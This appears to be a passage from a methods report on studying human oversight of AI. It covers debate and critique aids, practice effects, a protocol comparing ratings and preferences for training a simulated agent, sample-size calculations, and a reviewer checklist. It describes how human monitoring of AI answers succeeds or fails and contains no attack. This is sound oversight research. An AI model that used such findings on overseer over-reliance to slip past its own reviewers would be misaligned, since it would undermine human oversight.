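The accuracy curves for two oversight methods could cross as people gain practice. In Jain and colleagues' second round, showing people search results and quotations raised accuracy on the hardest sentences from 69.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023), while a single-turn debate made no reliable difference. By the third round, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the search results and quotations no longer helped reliably. Showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people less accurate (p = 0.004). Jain and colleagues attribute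 the change to practice, though weaker raters may also have been less likely to return. Protocol 1 follows the same people throughout, but it can detect only changes of about 9 points or more between the first and last ten judgements.

Wang and Baiocchi suggest different remedies depending on how a method's effect changes over time. If the method does harm at first but helps later, people may need more realistic practice or a simpler interface. If it helps at first and the benefit fades, people may be relying on it too much or ignoring it. Measuring accuracy separately on right and wrong answers can help distinguish over-reliance from neglect. Overseers who trust critiques too much will reject more right answers, while those who ignore them will drift back towards their unaided scores.

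An advantage found only in the first period could come from carryover or from a benefit that shrinks with practice. The team can look for carryover by comparing unaided work after debate with unaided work after critiques. But if both methods teach people equally, this comparison will miss the carryover, because the study has no baseline group that works unaided in both periods. The follow-up study would need about 77 people per method to detect a 7-point advantage at first use.

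Dropout matters less when few people leave. If six of 72 overseers stop during debate and would have gained 20 points less than the others, including them would lower debate's average advantage by about 1.7 points.

### Protocol 2: two ways of training an agent

The second protocol compares ratings with preferences for training a simulated robot to stack cups. It suits a company that will choose one method and give each overseer about an hour with an agent. It estimates the difference in agents' success rates between the two methods after 60 minutes of feedback from people who can already operate the interface. Each person trains an agent with only one method, because teaching habits and standards can carry over from one method to the other even when the agent starts afresh.

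| Stage | What the overseer does | What happens to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation, 30 minutes | Learns what good stacking looks like and judges 20 test clips | No agent yet |
| Method training, up to 30 minutes | Practises until the interface records the intended judgement on nine of ten obvious cases | Recordings only |
| Main session, six rounds of ten minutes | Gives ratings or preferences | A fresh agent learns after each round |
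| Final session a week later, 40 minutes | Marks mistakes made by two agents, one trained with each method | Both agents are frozen |

After the preparation stage, the team randomly assigns people to a method, separately for those with and without experience training robots or programs. Anyone who leaves during method training then counts as a dropout from that method. People who reach the 30-minute limit without meeting the criterion still continue to the main session, because excluding them would favour the harder method.

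Giving both methods the same amount of human time keeps the slower one from getting extra hours. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) did this when testing two interfaces for comparing an agent's behaviour, with seven three-minute rounds of feedback on each. All ten participants had experience with reinforcement learning and used both interfaces. In protocol 2, the agents also need the same amount of computing between rounds. Otherwise, the effect of extra computing could be mistaken for an effect of the feedback.

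After 20, 40 and 60 minutes, the team saves a copy of each agent and tests it without feedback on the same 200 starting positions, none of which appear during training. The result at 60 minutes is the primary outcome. Participants can take part online through HIPPO Gym, free software that Taylor and colleagues built for teaching agents through a website, although the team would probably have to add preference comparisons.

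In the final session, each overseer sees ten runs with a mistake and ten without from each agent. Half start with the agent trained under their own method, and half with the other. Other participants trained both agents, so no overseer has the advantage of judging an agent they trained. Everyone uses the same simple screen, which separates the overseers' skill from how easy the agents are to judge. Wang and Baiocchi call a change in people's unaided performance after using a tool the tool's "skilling effect". This session compares two methods, so it can show which leaves people better at spotting mistakes, but not whether either is better than no training.

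### The sample size for protocol 2

Each overseer and agent together provide one observation. Suppose the agents' true success rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which gives a variance of 400. Luck on 200 test positions adds at most 12.5. If the smallest difference that would change the company's choice is 12 points, the number of people per group for 80% power at the 5% level is

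*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 412.5/12² ≈ 45

A small-sample correction raises this to 46. The team recruits 52 people per group, or 104 in total, to allow for one in ten leaving early.

The required sample size depends heavily on how much the agents vary. With a standard deviation of 25 points, each group would need 71 people before allowing for dropout. Agents that either master a task or learn almost nothing, as many did in Knox and colleagues' Tetris experiment, could have a standard deviation of about 40 points, which would raise the requirement to about 175 people per group. The team should therefore use a pilot to find a task on which agents improve gradually. After the first 40 people finish, a statistician who doesn't know which method each person used can recalculate the standard deviation, and the team can increase the sample once.

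The team could also retrain agents on each person's recorded feedback. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) used the ratings from each of eight people for five training runs. If chance differences between training runs account for half of the variance of 400, averaging five runs per person would reduce the required sample from 46 to about 28 per group. But the retrained agents would learn from feedback on a different agent's behaviour, so protocol 2 uses them only in a secondary analysis.

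### Planned conclusions for protocol 2

If one method's agents lead at all three tests and the interval at 60 minutes excludes zero, the company should choose that method for similar tasks with about an hour of feedback. If the better agents' overseers are no better than the others at spotting mistakes in the final session, the advantage may come from how the algorithm uses the feedback.

If the curves cross, with one method ahead at 20 minutes and another at 60, and the change between those times is reliable, the choice of method depends on how much feedback the company can provide. If the correlation between an agent's two scores is 0.6, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 11 points. The team does not extend the curves beyond an hour.

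In this study, the first period is the first 20 minutes. If one method is significantly ahead in that period, and the whole interval for the difference at 60 minutes lies within 12 points of zero, the team would conclude that the method trains agents faster but doesn't produce noticeably better ones after an hour. If nearly all the agents succeed on nearly every test by then, the tests may be too easy to show a difference.

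If an overseer leaves during the main session, the team tests the unfinished agent at each remaining point, because a company would also be left with a half-trained agent. The team also reports dropout for each method as a separate result. It then recalculates the comparison as if the abandoned agents would have scored 30 points higher with a full hour of feedback. If eight of 52 people leave one group and two leave the other, this changes the difference between the methods by about 3.5 points. If the advantage is then no longer significant, the team reports that one method loses more people but draws no conclusion about which trains better agents.

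### A checklist for reviewers

Reports of crossover trials often omit information a reviewer needs. *Design, analysis, and presentation of crossover trials* (Mills, Chan and colleagues, 2009) examined 127 trials published in December 2000. Only 20% of the reports gave a sample-size calculation, 29% addressed carryover in their methods, and 12% adequately described how participants moved through the trial.

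CONSORT, a widely used set of reporting guidelines for randomised trials, now covers these points. Dwan, Li and colleagues (2019) adapted it for crossover trials in *CONSORT 2010 statement*. They ask researchers to justify the design, base the sample size on variation within people, and report participant losses separately for each sequence and period. They also recommend reporting the results for each method in each period, and the correlation between a person's scores, which helps others plan new studies. Parallel-group studies such as protocol 2 can follow the general guideline, updated in the *CONSORT 2025 statement*.

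Medical guidance needs some adaptation for studies of overseers, because what they learn may not fade. Li's *Risk of Bias Tool 2 for Crossover Trials* explains how reviewers check whether the sequences have equal numbers of people or, if not, whether the analysis allows for period effects. They also check whether carryover has had time to disappear. McKenzie and colleagues say that crossovers of whole groups, such as hospitals, are unsuitable for educational interventions with lasting effects. A crossover can still suit overseers who will switch between methods in real use, so a reviewer should ask which effects last and which method they favour.

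Reviewers also need to check the statistics separately. Li notes that the tool does not cover unit-of-analysis errors, such as analysing a crossover trial's data as if they came from separate groups. In *Including variants on randomized trials*, Higgins, Eldridge and Li (2024) advise considering a report at risk of bias if it gives only first-period results.

| Question for the reviewer | Warning sign |
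|---|---|
| Which difference does the study estimate, and at what stage of practice? | The paper calls one method "better" without saying for whom or when |
| Why does each overseer use one method, or several? | The only reason is that a crossover needs fewer people |
| Did researchers assign methods or orders at random, after any test of ability? | Everyone used the same order, or one method started months later |
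| Are the sequences equal in size, or does the analysis adjust for period? | Unequal groups and a simple average |
| What could people carry over, and which method would it favour? | "We included a break" is the whole answer |
| Did each method have comparable questions, training, feedback and pay? | One method always had the same question set, or more practice |
| If the agent learns, did everyone start with a fresh one and face the same tests? | Overseers' impressions are the only measure of progress |
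| Does the sample size come from variation between people or agents? | The calculation counts every judgement or test run as independent |
| Does the analysis allow methods to help some people and questions more than others? | A standard error based on the total number of judgements |
| Does the paper report every method in every period? | Only the first period appears, after a significant carryover test |
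| How many people left each method and sequence, when and why? | Only people who finished appear in the results |
| How often did overseers accept right answers and reject wrong ones? | Overall accuracy is no higher than accepting every AI answer |
| Did the researchers write down their conclusions for different results in advance? | The stage of practice in the headline is the one with the largest difference |
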